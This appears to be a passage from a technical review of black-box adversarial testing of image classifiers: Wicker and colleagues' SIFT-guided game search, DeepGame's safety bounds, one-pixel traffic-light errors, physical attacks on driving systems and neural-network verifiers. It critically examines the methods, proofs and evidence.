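The reward also depends on the choice of distance. L0 always gives rewards of 1 or less, but L1, L2 and L-infinity distances can be below 1, which gives rewards above 1. For example, an L2 distance of 0.2 gives a reward of 5. The rule assumes that rewards don't exceed 1, so larger ones may lead the search to spend too little time on new branches. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 would make the same reward 255 times smaller and shift the search toward new branches.

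One remedy is to change the weight of the exploration term. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) writes this term as C<sub>p</sub>√(ln n / n<sub>j</sub>), where a low constant C<sub>p</sub> means little exploration. Wicker and colleagues set C<sub>p</sub> to √2, or about 1.41. In the example, the program would choose A only if C<sub>p</sub> were below about 0.076.

Wu and colleagues rescale the reward instead. Since DeepGame adds up distances, r<sub>j</sub>/n<sub>j</sub> is the average distance for child j, and its score is

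d · n<sub>j</sub> / r<sub>j</sub> + √(2 ln n / n<sub>j</sub>)

The first part is d divided by the average distance. It is about 1 for a branch that reaches errors only at the edge of the allowed region, and larger for better branches. Suppose d is 40. If every playout through A ends at distance 8 and every playout through B ends at distance 10, the first parts are 5 and 4. The full scores are 5.63 and 5.09, so A has the higher score.

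DeepGame draws a child at random with probability proportional to its score, rather than always choosing the higher score, so A has a 52.5% chance. As the exploration terms shrink, that chance rises towards 5/9 (about 56%) and never goes higher unless the distances change. The rule of Wicker and colleagues responds more slowly to small rewards at first, but in the long run it gives nearly all the visits to the better branch. DeepGame's random draw therefore loses much of the benefit of its rescaling, which corrects the imbalance in the score.

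### Good averages and good examples

A tester wants the nearest adversarial example, but both scoring rules use a branch's average result. Suppose that branch C has had ten playouts, nine ending at distance 20 and one at distance 2, and that all ten playouts of branch D ended at distance 10. The mean reward is 0.095 for C and 0.100 for D. If the program had to commit to a move now, it would choose D and abandon the branch with the nearest example. Averaging the distances instead puts C further behind, at 18.2 against 10 for D.

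More visits to C would partly solve this, because the program would learn which moves after C led to the good result and repeat them. DeepGame also stores the best image found at each node, so it cannot lose a good example by moving to another branch. The stored image does not affect the scores, though, so the program may still search too little around it.

A single playout is usually far from the best result because random play changes many pixels unnecessarily. The four images steered towards "crane", "fountain", "castle" and "bell" each come from one unrefined playout and took between 572 and 2,553 pixel changes. The documentation of *SafeCV* lists settings for how many changes to make at each step and how many pixels to remove at each "backtracking" step. Backtracking presumably lets the program undo unnecessary changes once it has found an error. The documentation also describes the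 two-player game as a later addition, so the public code may not follow the published algorithm closely.

### When to stop

Wicker and colleagues cite a guarantee that the search converges to the best strategy once it has explored the whole tree, but the trees here are so large that this will never happen. In experiments on small random games with two to eight moves per turn, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of trials needed to settle on the right move grew roughly with the square root of the size of the tree. If the same held for the game on small images, the search would need about 10<sup>30</sup> trials.

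The proof of the guarantee also had a gap. The rewards at a node depend on choices further down the tree, and those choices change as the search proceeds. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the original proof wrongly treats certain quantities as independent. They prove convergence for a different exploration term, proportional to n<sup>1/4</sup> / √n<sub>j</sub>, which grows faster with n than the original and so would not give small rewards more weight.

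Even a search that is certain to converge can be slower than checking everything. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, study an artificial game in which the best reward lies at the end of a long chain of moves. Leaving the chain early gives a high reward, and each further move makes the reward for leaving slightly smaller, so the upper confidence bound keeps sending the search back to the early exits. By their inequalities, a chain of 16 moves takes at least 80 trillion trials, although a full tree with two choices at each of 16 turns has only 65,536 paths. An image could cause a similar problem if an error needed a particular combination of pixels and most of the steps towards it made the playouts worse. No one has shown how often real networks behave like this.

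In practice, the program stops when it has gone a fixed number of iterations without finding a nearer adversarial example. The tester chooses a small number ε, and the limit is 1/ε, rounded up. Wicker and colleagues use values such as 0.1 and 0.05, which allow 10 and 20 iterations without improvement. They call this 1/ε-convergence, but it is only a stopping rule. If each iteration had a 5% chance of finding a nearer example, the search would still go 10 iterations without success 60% of the time, and 20 iterations 36% of the time.

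The plots offered as evidence of convergence show the best severity so far, the severity from the current iteration and the average over the last ten iterations. The average moves towards the best value as the search continues. This is partly because the plots count an iteration that finds no error as having found the best example again, so ten failures in a row would make the average equal the best value.

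For two MNIST digits, the search found an error after two pixel changes, and Wicker and colleagues confirmed that no error was possible with fewer. They do not describe the check, but it could be quick. If every changed pixel is set to 0 or 1, ruling out an error from a single pixel takes at most 1,568 queries, while checking every combination of ten pixels would take about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

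## What errors did SIFT-guided tests find in trained networks?

Wicker and colleagues found errors in every network they tested. The most worrying were in their traffic-light classifier, where changing one pixel could make the network label a red light as green. They also printed an altered photograph to challenge researchers who doubted that adversarial examples would fool a moving camera. Both experiments are relevant to self-driving cars, but the evidence they provide is narrow.

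### One-pixel errors on traffic lights

Nexar, which makes a dashboard-camera app, released 18,659 labelled photographs for a public competition to recognise traffic lights. Networks had to label each photograph "red", "green" or "no traffic light". Wicker and colleagues tested one of the leading entries, which works on colour images of 112 by 112 pixels, by running their search on 1,000 images.

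Changing an average of 4.85 of an image's 37,632 dimensions was enough to change its label. The search took 0.303 seconds per image, including reading and writing the files. Wicker and colleagues then tried to make the network label as "green" the 500 images it had not already labelled that way. They succeeded with all of them, at an average L0 distance of 3.23 and in about 0.21 seconds each. In one example, changing a single pixel made the network label a red light "green" with 95% confidence.

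Since one move can change three dimensions, a distance of 3.23 usually means that little more than one pixel changed. But Kwiatkowska (2018), a talk by a co-author of the paper titled *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, gives an average of 3 pixel changes. The paper's appendix fits the smaller figure better, because for many images the search found a one-pixel error within eight playouts. These images probably have many such errors, since the search found one so quickly.

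Forcing the label "green" took fewer changes on average than forcing any change of label (the untargeted search). A perfect search could not produce this result on a single image, because every change to "green" is also a change of label. But the untargeted average also includes the 500 images that were "green" to begin with. If both searches came close to the nearest errors, those images needed at least 6.47 changed dimensions on average, twice as many as the rest. The network switched to "green" more easily than away from it, and a false "green" is the more dangerous error for a driver.

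### A small network from third place

Wicker and colleagues cite Alon Burg's entry in the Nexar competition, which came third in Nexar's results, although they describe the network as the winner. Nexar scored entries on file size as well as accuracy because it wanted models that could run on a device. Burg's network has only three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and takes up 1.2 megabytes. At the usual four bytes per parameter, that is about 300,000 parameters, half as many as in the network that Wicker and colleagues used for MNIST digits. They retrained Burg's network and reached about 87% accuracy on test images.

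The actual winner was David Brailovsky, whose entry combined three networks and reached 94.955%. This better classifier also made a mistake that resembles a few-pixel error. In *How I learned deep learning in 10 weeks and won $5,000*, Brailovsky shows a photograph in which glare put a green dot on a palm tree, and he suspects the dot led his model to report a green light.

Wicker and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 1,000 images. Brailovsky counted 53% red lights, 28% green lights and 19% scenes without a light in the labelled data, so the 500 images forced to "green" may include many with no traffic light. The other half of the sample was already "green", which is more than would be expected from those proportions and a network with 87% accuracy. The paper also does not mention removing images that the network already got wrong. A random thousand would include about 130 of these,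 and changing a wrong label can correct it.

One pixel in the network's input can also cover many pixels in the camera's picture. If the software shrinks a picture from 1,120 pixels wide to 112 by averaging, each input pixel covers a 10-by-10 block of the original. A single faulty sensor pixel would shift that block's average by at most 1% of the full range. To reproduce the one-pixel errors, someone would have to change the whole block or tamper with the image after the software shrinks it.

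Wu and colleagues repeat the same averages and examples in their paper on DeepGame, so the two papers provide evidence from only one experiment. It is strong evidence that this small network was fragile, but much weaker evidence about the larger networks that entered the same competition, which Wicker and colleagues did not test.

### Digits and ImageNet photographs

The MNIST network was more than 99% accurate, but changing two pixels made it label a 2 as "7" with 70% confidence and a 6 as "5" with 50%. Other examples took four or six changes, and the searches converged within about 50 iterations. The wrong labels often had confidence near 50%, as expected when a search stops as soon as the label changes.

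The search needed far more changes for its four examples on VGG16, a much larger network from 2014:

| Original label | New label | Pixel changes | Confidence in the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark | Tiger shark | 113 | 42% |
| Crutch | Bakery | 143 | Not given |
| Ice lolly | Nipple (of a baby's bottle) | 241 | 30% |
| Pinwheel | Radio telescope | 287 | 21% |

These changes affect between 0.2% and 0.6% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Their sizes are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error. The plots for the shark and the crutch cover only 20 playouts, so a longer search might have found much nearer errors. Mistaking a crutch for a bakery is also more serious than mistaking one kind of shark for another, but the distance does not reflect this. The four examples show that VGG16 made such errors, but not how common they were, which would require a success rate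 over a larger sample.

### A printed traffic light

The remaining case involved YOLO, an object detector, which draws boxes around the objects in a scene and labels each box. Wicker and colleagues photographed a few traffic lights in Oxford, searched for adversarial examples and printed one of the altered pictures. They photographed the print from several angles and distances. In the photographs they show, YOLO labels the altered lights as ovens, microwaves, television screens and, once, a pizza.

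They presented this as a rebuttal of *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), which had argued that camera movement removes most of the danger. Lu and colleagues altered pictures of stop signs with three gradient-based methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For one method, the share of adversarial examples that stopped working once printed and photographed rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

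They also attached altered prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely made a mistake. It labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the others. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still recognise the sign.

Their evidence has weaknesses. At 1.5 metres YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered prints, so the comparison at that distance is based on few signs. One attack, designed for a classifier, even worked better from further away, probably because its pattern was coarser. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their attack on the detector also targeted irrelevant outputs and may have been weak. Their title is also stronger than their conclusion, which they limit to existing methods. They leave open whether someone could build examples that work from most views.

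The Oxford print shows that an altered sign can work from several positions. This is compatible with the report by Lu and colleagues that most altered signs failed from most positions. Wicker and colleagues give no success rate and do not say how many photographs they took, so nobody can compare the print's reliability with the earlier results.

### Stable keypoints do not make stable errors

Wicker and colleagues attribute the print's success to the stability of SIFT's keypoints when an image shrinks or rotates. But SIFT only guides the choice of pixels to change in the original digital picture. YOLO processes photographs of the print, and its response to the changed pixels may not be as stable as the keypoints. The search also checks each altered image from only one view, so it doesn't favor changes that would also work from other views.

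If the camera moves back until the picture is half as wide, each new pixel averages four old ones, so a one-pixel white dot on a black background falls in brightness from 1 to 0.25. At a quarter of the original width, its brightness is about 0.06. SIFT may still find the traffic light's keypoints at that size, although the dot has almost vanished.

High contrast could explain the print's success just as well. Two of the methods Lu and colleagues used changed each value by at most 0.2 on the same scale, and neighbouring changes in opposite directions partly cancel when a camera averages them. The white dot still differs from its background by 0.25 after the picture has shrunk by half. A fair test would be to print equally bright dots in random places and check whether they fail sooner than dots placed with SIFT. Wicker and colleagues did not run this comparison.

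### Designing for a moving camera

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, gave a more direct answer to the question that Lu and colleagues had left open. Instead of altering an image for one view, they simulated many views and optimised the average result. Let t be a random change of view, lighting or camera noise, and let y be the wrong label they wanted. They looked for an altered object x′ that maximised

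E<sub>t</sub>[log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here E<sub>t</sub> is the average over the random changes, P is the network's confidence in y, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x. The weight λ sets how heavily to penalize visible differences.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it "rifle". In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it "rifle" 82 times, gave it another wrong label 16 times and labelled it a turtle twice. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 of 100 photographs. The method needs the network's gradients, and covering a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change. A SIFT-guided search could also test each altered image in, say, 40 simulated views, but that would take 40 times as many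 queries.

Three of the four researchers behind the stop-sign paper also revised its message within months. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) showed that physical adversarial examples were possible, using printed stop signs that fooled a detector viewing them from a moving car. These signs needed large, obvious changes. Only the most extreme pattern worked well, and its success varied. Against a background of trees, the detector missed a dark version of that sign in all 17 distant frames but found it in 8 of 11 close ones.

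### Tests on cars and real traffic lights

In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, a review of a decade of research, Yan and Yin (2025) still call such attacks a huge risk. Tests on complete driving systems have had more mixed results.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They designed stickers using publicly available networks, then checked whether the stickers could hide stop signs and speed limits from the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but some attacks worked every time on a particular car.

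A likely reason for the low overall rate is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide the sign, an attack must then succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. Memory helps an attack that creates fake signs. With only a 10% chance at each of the ten moments, such an attack succeeds at least once in 65% of approaches. Lu and colleagues were right that a car's use of many frames matters, but it can also help an attacker.

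*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) also tested traffic light detectors. The researchers placed printed patches underneath the lights, since an attacker can't easily reach the lamps. They had full access to the detectors and trained the patches to make them report red lights as green. In digital tests, the patches caused this error in YOLOv7 and YOLOv8. Outdoors, with a portable traffic light, patches 60 and 75 centimetres wide could stop a detector from reporting red, but a 45-centimetre patch lost its effect as the camera moved away.

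Pavlitska and colleagues then tried their patches on a self-driving research car and found it harder to fool than a detector alone. The car combines detections from several cameras with earlier frames and a map of where the lights are. Burg's classifier used only one shrunken image, and Wicker and colleagues call their traffic-light example somewhat artificial because a real car would also use other sensors. The one-pixel errors they found are a reason not to rely on that classifier alone to recognize a red light, but don't show how often a car would run one.

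## If the search finds no error, is the network safe?

A search that finds no error has tested only the images it generated. Wicker and colleagues write that a network is safe when their algorithm cannot find adversarial examples, but they mean a search that has explored the whole game, which is not feasible here. Even a complete search would leave out most images, because moves that only set pixels to black or white cannot change a pixel to half brightness.

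A proof of safety needs an argument that extends the results from the tested images to the untested ones between them. Wicker and colleagues gave a first version of this argument, but it has two serious faults. Wu and colleagues reworked it for DeepGame.

### The grid and the maximum safe radius

For a step size τ, a grid image is one that differs from the original image x by a whole number of steps in every dimension. If τ is 0.1, a black pixel can take 11 values, from 0 to 1. An MNIST digit drawn in pure black and white therefore has 11<sup>784</sup> grid images, or about 10<sup>816</sup>. That number is finite, but infinitely many images lie between the grid points.

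The maximum safe radius (MSR) of x is the distance from x to its nearest adversarial example, so the network labels every closer image correctly. The finite version (FMSR) is the distance from x to the nearest adversarial example on the grid. If the grid has none within d, the largest distance the tester allows, Wu and colleagues set FMSR just above d.

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on the radius. For example, an error at distance 3 shows that the radius is at most 3. A lower bound is much harder to get, because it requires a proof that no error exists closer than the bound.

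### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network could in principle label two neighbouring grid images correctly and still go wrong halfway between them. The Lipschitz constant rules this out when the grid is fine enough. Let N(x, c) be the network's confidence in label c for image x. The constant K<sub>c</sub> is a number for which

|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ K<sub>c</sub> · ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of images. It limits how much the confidence can change per unit of distance.

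Suppose the confidence is 0.8 for the correct label and 0.2 for its only rival, and both constants are 2. The first can fall and the second can rise by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap of 0.6 shrinks by at most 4 per unit. No image within 0.15 of this one can have a different label. In general, this safe distance is the gap, or margin, divided by the sum of the two constants.

Networks built from the usual layers all have Lipschitz constants, but someone has to find them. Wu and colleagues assume the tester already knows one. They note that a loose constant is easy to compute, but it gives a short safe distance. With constants of 200 instead of 2, the safe distance in the example shrinks from 0.15 to 0.0015.

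A black-box tester also can't get a Lipschitz constant from queries alone. Two queries can show that the output changes at least at a certain rate between two images, but not that it changes no faster elsewhere. FastLin and CROWN, the estimation methods that Wu and colleagues cite, need the network's architecture and parameters. So even if the search for errors is black-box, proving that there are none requires information from inside the network.

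### Covering the space between grid images

Wu and colleagues call an image a misclassification aggregator for a distance β if any error within β of it implies that the network mislabels the image itself. So if the network labels an aggregator correctly, it also labels every image within β correctly.

The next step is to choose β so that no image falls outside the reach of the grid. The worst-placed image sits at the centre of a grid cell, where each of the n dimensions is τ/2 from the nearest grid value. Under the distance L<sub>k</sub>, the centre is half of d(k, τ) from the corners, where

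d(k, τ) = (n · τ<sup>k</sup>)<sup>1/k</sup>

is the length of the cell's diagonal. This length depends heavily on the distance chosen:

| Distance | Half the diagonal | MNIST digit, τ = 0.1 | Colour image of 112 by 112, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | nτ/2 | 39.2 | 1,881.6 |
| L2 | √n · τ/2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| L-infinity | τ/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Now suppose that every grid image is an aggregator for half the diagonal. Take the nearest adversarial example, which lies at distance MSR from x. Some grid image lies within half a diagonal of it, and because that grid image is an aggregator, the network must mislabel it too. Its distance from x is at most MSR + ½d(k, τ), so FMSR cannot be larger than that. FMSR also cannot be smaller than MSR, because every grid image is an image. Together these give

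FMSR − ½d(k, τ) ≤ MSR ≤ FMSR

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so with a grid step of 0.1, the L2 diagonal of a grid cell is 28 × 0.1 = 2.8. The estimated radius can be too large by up to half the diagonal, or 1.4. If the nearest misclassified image on the grid were at distance 3, the true radius would be between 1.6 and 3. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take a step of about 0.007, or 140 steps from black to white.

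With a step of 1/255, the grid would contain every image that an ordinary greyscale file can store. A tester who cared only about those images would not need a Lipschitz constant, but would have to check about 10<sup>1888</sup> of them.

The proof also has a gap at the edge of the allowed region, where the grid image closest to a given image may lie just outside. Under L-infinity with d = 0.19 and τ = 0.1, an image with one pixel changed by 0.19 is 0.09 from the nearest grid image inside the region, which is more than half the diagonal of a grid cell (0.05). Extending the search outward by half a diagonal closes the gap.

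### A condition that already implies safety

The requirement on the grid images is much stronger than it looks. In the MNIST example, each grid image must be an aggregator for 1.4, but its neighbours on the grid are only 0.1 away. The original is a grid image that the network labels correctly, so the network must also label every image within 1.4 of it correctly, including its neighbours. Those neighbours are aggregators too, so the same holds for every image within 1.4 of them. Repeating the argument shows that the network labels every image in the allowed region correctly.

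The condition therefore cannot hold if there is an error at distance 3 and d is greater than 3. The same is true under L2 for any image with at least four dimensions, because half the diagonal is then at least as long as one step. For real images under L2, the inequality can only certify a region that contains no errors. When errors exist, the condition fails and the inequality gives no estimate of the radius, although Wu and colleagues present it as a way to estimate that radius.

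They check the condition with the Lipschitz constants. At every grid image, the safe distance calculated from the margin must be at least half the diagonal. With two constants of 2 and a step of 0.1, the margin would have to be 1.4 × 4 = 5.6, but the difference between two confidences cannot exceed 1. Even with the largest possible margin of 1, the step would have to be below about 0.018.

### Two faults in the 2018 theorem

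In the original version, Wicker and colleagues claim that L1 balls of radius τ/2 around the grid images cover the space. They write in the appendix that this follows from the definitions, but it is true only in one dimension. In two dimensions, a grid cell is a square with sides of length τ. Its centre is τ/2 from each corner horizontally and τ/2 vertically, so its L1 distance from every corner is τ. This is twice the radius of the balls, so none of them covers the centre.

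Under L1, the balls are diamonds that touch halfway along each side of the square and cover half its area. In three dimensions they cover a sixth of the cell, and in n dimensions 1/n! of it. For an MNIST digit, that fraction is about one part in 10<sup>1930</sup>. Errors could fill almost all of the space without contradicting the assumption that every grid image is an aggregator for τ/2.

Wicker and colleagues note that another distance would work if its balls cover the region. L-infinity is a simple fix, because its balls of radius τ/2 are cubes that fit together without gaps. L1 needs a radius of nτ/2, where n is the number of dimensions. The later paper uses half the diagonal, which gives the right radius for each distance and grows with the number of dimensions except under L-infinity.

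The other fault is in the rule for choosing the step τ. Wicker and colleagues define ℓ as the smallest change in the confidence for an image's label when moving to any image with a different label, and they require τ to be at most 2ℓ/K. But two images on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close, and the Lipschitz condition then implies that the confidence for the first image's label is almost equal at both. So ℓ is zero for any network that uses more than one label, and no positive τ satisfies the rule.

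They suggest estimating ℓ from the training and test images. The estimate would be positive only because the sample is unlikely to contain pairs right next to a boundary. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the margin at each grid image instead of one minimum for all images.

### Closing in from above and below

Nobody can check the full grid, so DeepGame tries to narrow the range that must contain the radius. Tree search gives the upper bound, which falls whenever the program finds a nearer error. Wu and colleagues get the lower bound with A*, an algorithm best known for finding shortest routes.

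A* also grows a tree from the original image, but without random playouts. It scores each unexplored image by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance still to go, then expands the image with the lowest score. The estimate, called a heuristic, is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Wu and colleagues use the safe distance from the Lipschitz constants as their heuristic. In the earlier example, the heuristic would be 0.15, since no error can be closer than that. Once the program has explored every image down to some depth of the tree without finding an error, it reports the distance at that depth as a lower bound.

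This scoring is sound for L1 but not for L2, the distance used in their MNIST example. Suppose an error appears when two pixels are each 0.1 brighter, at an L2 distance of 0.141 from the original. After the first change, the distance covered is 0.1 and the heuristic can be as high as 0.1, which gives a score of 0.2. Each part is correct, but adding L2 distances at right angles overestimates the total, so A* might report a more distant error first. A loose Lipschitz constant reduces the overestimate by keeping the heuristic small.

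Under L2, images at the same depth can be at different distances from the original, although Wu and colleagues also state that they are all equally far from it. With a step of 0.1, two steps on one pixel give a distance of 0.2, while one step on each of two pixels gives 0.141. A valid lower bound has to use the smaller distance. The bound also applies only to grid images unless the step is fine enough to cover the gaps between them.

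The example is an MNIST image of a 4, with features taken from measured sensitivity instead of SIFT. After a few iterations, the upper bound on the radius was 2.84 and the lower bound 0.012. The true radius could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of 237. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a distance of 0.012 allows one pixel to change by three levels, or nine pixels by one level each. Even if the lower bound is sound, it rules out only errors from changes far too faint to see.

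The lower bound rises slowly because the number of images to check grows very quickly with the number of changes. With a step of 0.1, an MNIST digit has up to 1.2 million variants in which two pixels change by one step. There are up to 640 million variants with three changes and 250 billion with four, and four changes reach an L2 distance of only 0.2. Wu and colleagues prove that the time needed to solve the game exactly is exponential in the number of dimensions. In their experiments, an iteration of tree search typically took minutes. Iterations of A* also took minutes at first but could take hours once the tree had grown.

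They divided the same digit into ten features and allowed changes in two of them, then in more, up to all ten. The program always had 10 iterations of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as more features were allowed to change.

### No guarantee for L0

Wu and colleagues say that their guarantees do not extend to L0, the distance used for the few-pixel results on traffic lights. A finer grid does not help. If an error needs one pixel at brightness 0.5437, the nearest grid image may have that pixel at 0.54 or 0.544, but it still differs from the error in one pixel, so the L0 distance between them stays at 1 however small the step becomes.

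The check that found no one-pixel errors on two MNIST digits could have missed some if it tried only black and white, because changing a pixel to an intermediate grey also counts as one change under L0.

### From images to videos

*Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019) applies the same method to networks that recognise actions in short clips. These networks process each frame and then use a recurrent part, which carries information from one frame to the next. The game changes optical flow, a record of how each pixel appears to move between two frames. Player I picks the flow between one pair of frames, player II alters it, and the program then imposes the altered flow on the original frames.

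A* again computes the lower bound, but a gradient-based search replaces tree search for the upper bound. For a clip of a hammer throw, the upper bound was 5,670.31 after 20 iterations and the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000, both in L2 distance. The network labelled the altered clip at the upper bound "front crawl" with 99.86% confidence. Computing the gradient took about 30 minutes per frame.

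These distances are measured in flow, so they are hard to translate into visible changes, but the Lipschitz constant limits the network's response to changes in the frames. Connecting the two requires knowing how much the frames change when the flow changes. Wu and Kwiatkowska say this depends on the method used to extract the flow, but they do not pursue the question. They also observe that brightening a frame hardly affects its flow, so a small distance in flow can accompany an obvious change in the picture.

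A further test brightened all the pixels of a frame together. After only ten iterations, the lower bound reached 548.68, ten times the earlier figure. Changing all the pixels together leaves the search far fewer choices, but the resulting bound covers only changes in brightness.

### What dedicated verifiers can prove

Most current verifiers use bound propagation, which calculates limits on the outputs that a whole region of inputs can produce, instead of using the grid. Suppose a tiny network has inputs a, between 0.4 and 0.6, and b, between 0.1 and 0.15. Its score for the correct label is 2a − b, and its score for the wrong label is a + b. The first score lies between 0.65 and 1.1 and the second between 0.5 and 0.75. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show that the correct label always scores higher. But the difference between the scores is a − 2b, which is never below 0.4 − 0.3 =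 0.1. This proves, without any test images, that the correct label scores higher for every input in the region.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, such as replacing negative values with zero. A verifier encloses these steps between straight lines, which makes the limits looser. If the limits become too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates new limits for each, a procedure called branch and bound. These calculations require the network's parameters.

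An annual competition compares such tools. Each problem consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, took first place. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it won again in 2026. Second place that year went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code.

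The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems, many of them outside image recognition. Its image classifiers included networks far larger than the MNIST network in DeepGame's example:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with simplified weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 480 seconds |
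| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Residual network for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes on average |

The organisers set these problems, and tools may run out of time on them. But some proofs are now easy. The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 problems first removed the images that basic bound propagation could already verify, so that the rest would be challenging. Those networks were easier to verify because they had been trained with the same kind of bounds.

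The vision transformer problems are far from everyday image recognition. The networks have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each image value may change by at most 1/255, a single brightness level. Both competition reports still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

A proof can also fail to hold for the running program, because many verification methods treat numbers as exact while computers round them. For this reason, the organisers tightened their rules in 2026, and a counterexample must now respect the input limits exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the organisers do not count the result as refuting another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in such borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

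SobolBox, which finished 12th of the 13 tools entered, comes close to treating a failed search as a proof. It samples inputs and refines the most promising ones. If all the outputs it finds are within the permitted range, it reports that no error exists. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, since an input it didn't sample may produce a more extreme output.

Verifiers can in principle give guarantees for L0 as well, by treating each set of pixels that may change as a separate problem. Some of the VGG16 problems already let only one randomly chosen pixel vary. To prove that changing any two pixels of an MNIST digit cannot cause an error, a verifier could let one pair take any brightness while holding the other pixels fixed, then repeat the proof for all 306,936 pairs.

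## Which parts of an image are easiest to exploit?

The maximum safe radius describes an image as a whole. To compare its parts, DeepGame uses a second measure, feature robustness. Player I picks one of the features into which the tester has divided the image, and player II looks for the smallest change inside it that causes an error. The players cooperate when DeepGame estimates the maximum safe radius, but for feature robustness player I works against player II by picking the feature where this smallest change is largest.

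### The feature that holds out longest

Let r<sub>λ</sub> be the radius of a single feature λ, meaning the distance from the original image x to the nearest misclassified image that differs from x only inside λ:

r<sub>λ</sub> = min ‖x′ − x‖, over all x′ with N(x′) ≠ N(x) and x′ = x outside λ

Feature robustness is the largest of these radii:

FR = max r<sub>λ</sub>, over all features λ

If a feature contains no error within the search limit d, its radius counts as just above d. When the whole image is one feature, there is only one radius to choose from, so FR equals the maximum safe radius. With several features, FR is the same or larger, because confining the changes to one feature can rule out errors but can't add any.

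In the invented example of the cat photograph, the radii are 3 for the sky and the cat, 4 for the trees and 5 for the grass, so feature robustness is 5. The smallest change anywhere in the image that causes an error alters two pixels. These pixels must lie in different features, because if both were in one feature, its radius would be 2.

| Pixels an attacker may change | Changes anywhere | Changes within one feature |
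|---|---|---|
| 1 | No error | No error |
| 2 | Error | No error |
| 3 | Error | Errors in the sky and the cat |
| 4 | Error | Errors in the sky, the cat and the trees |
| 5 or more | Error | Errors in every feature |

Min Wu, first author of the DeepGame paper, works through the same example in a doctoral thesis. All four features are fragile with a budget of seven pixels, but with a budget of four, a defender can still prevent errors by restricting the changes to the grass. When the search limit d is 4, the program finds no error in the grass and reports a value just above 4, although the true value is 5.

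Few defenders can restrict an attacker to the grass, and an attacker with a free choice would target the sky or the cat. Feature robustness depends only on the strongest feature, so it would still be 5 even if changing a single pixel in the sky were enough to cause an error. To find the easiest part to exploit, a tester has to compare the radii of the separate features and find the smallest.

### Choosing again at every turn

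The cat example uses what Wu calls a simpler variant, in which player I picks one feature and all the changes are confined to it. In the full game, player I picks a feature again before every move, which can make errors harder to reach.

Suppose an image has two features, A and B, with two pixels each, and every move turns one pixel white. The network makes an error once both pixels of A are white or both pixels of B are. In the simpler variant, player I chooses a feature only once, and the error takes two changes. In the full game, player I can choose again, so it picks A for the first move and B for the second. Each feature then has one white pixel, and the error takes a third change. Player I can always stay with one feature, so the full game never gives a lower value than the simpler variant. But a higher value, like the 3 here, need not be the radius of any feature.

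### Lower bounds from alpha-beta pruning

A*, which supplies the lower bounds for the maximum safe radius, always extends the line of play that looks shortest. This works when both players want a short distance, but in the competitive game player I avoids such lines. DeepGame therefore uses alpha-beta pruning for the competitive game, a method best known from chess programs.

The method calculates the value of each position from the positions that can follow it, taking the highest value on player I's turns and the lowest on player II's. It also keeps track of alpha, the best result that player I can already be sure of, and beta, the best that player II can be sure of. Once alpha is at least as high as beta, the rest of the branch cannot affect the outcome, so the program skips it.

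For example, alpha is 5 once the program has finished with the grass. It then searches the sky and finds an error after three changes. The sky is now worth at most 3 to player I, who will never prefer it to the grass, so the program can skip the rest of the sky. If it had started with the sky, it would have skipped less. With the best possible order, alpha-beta pruning examines roughly the square root of the number of positions in the full tree, which is still 10<sup>30</sup> for the estimated 10<sup>60</sup> positions for small images.

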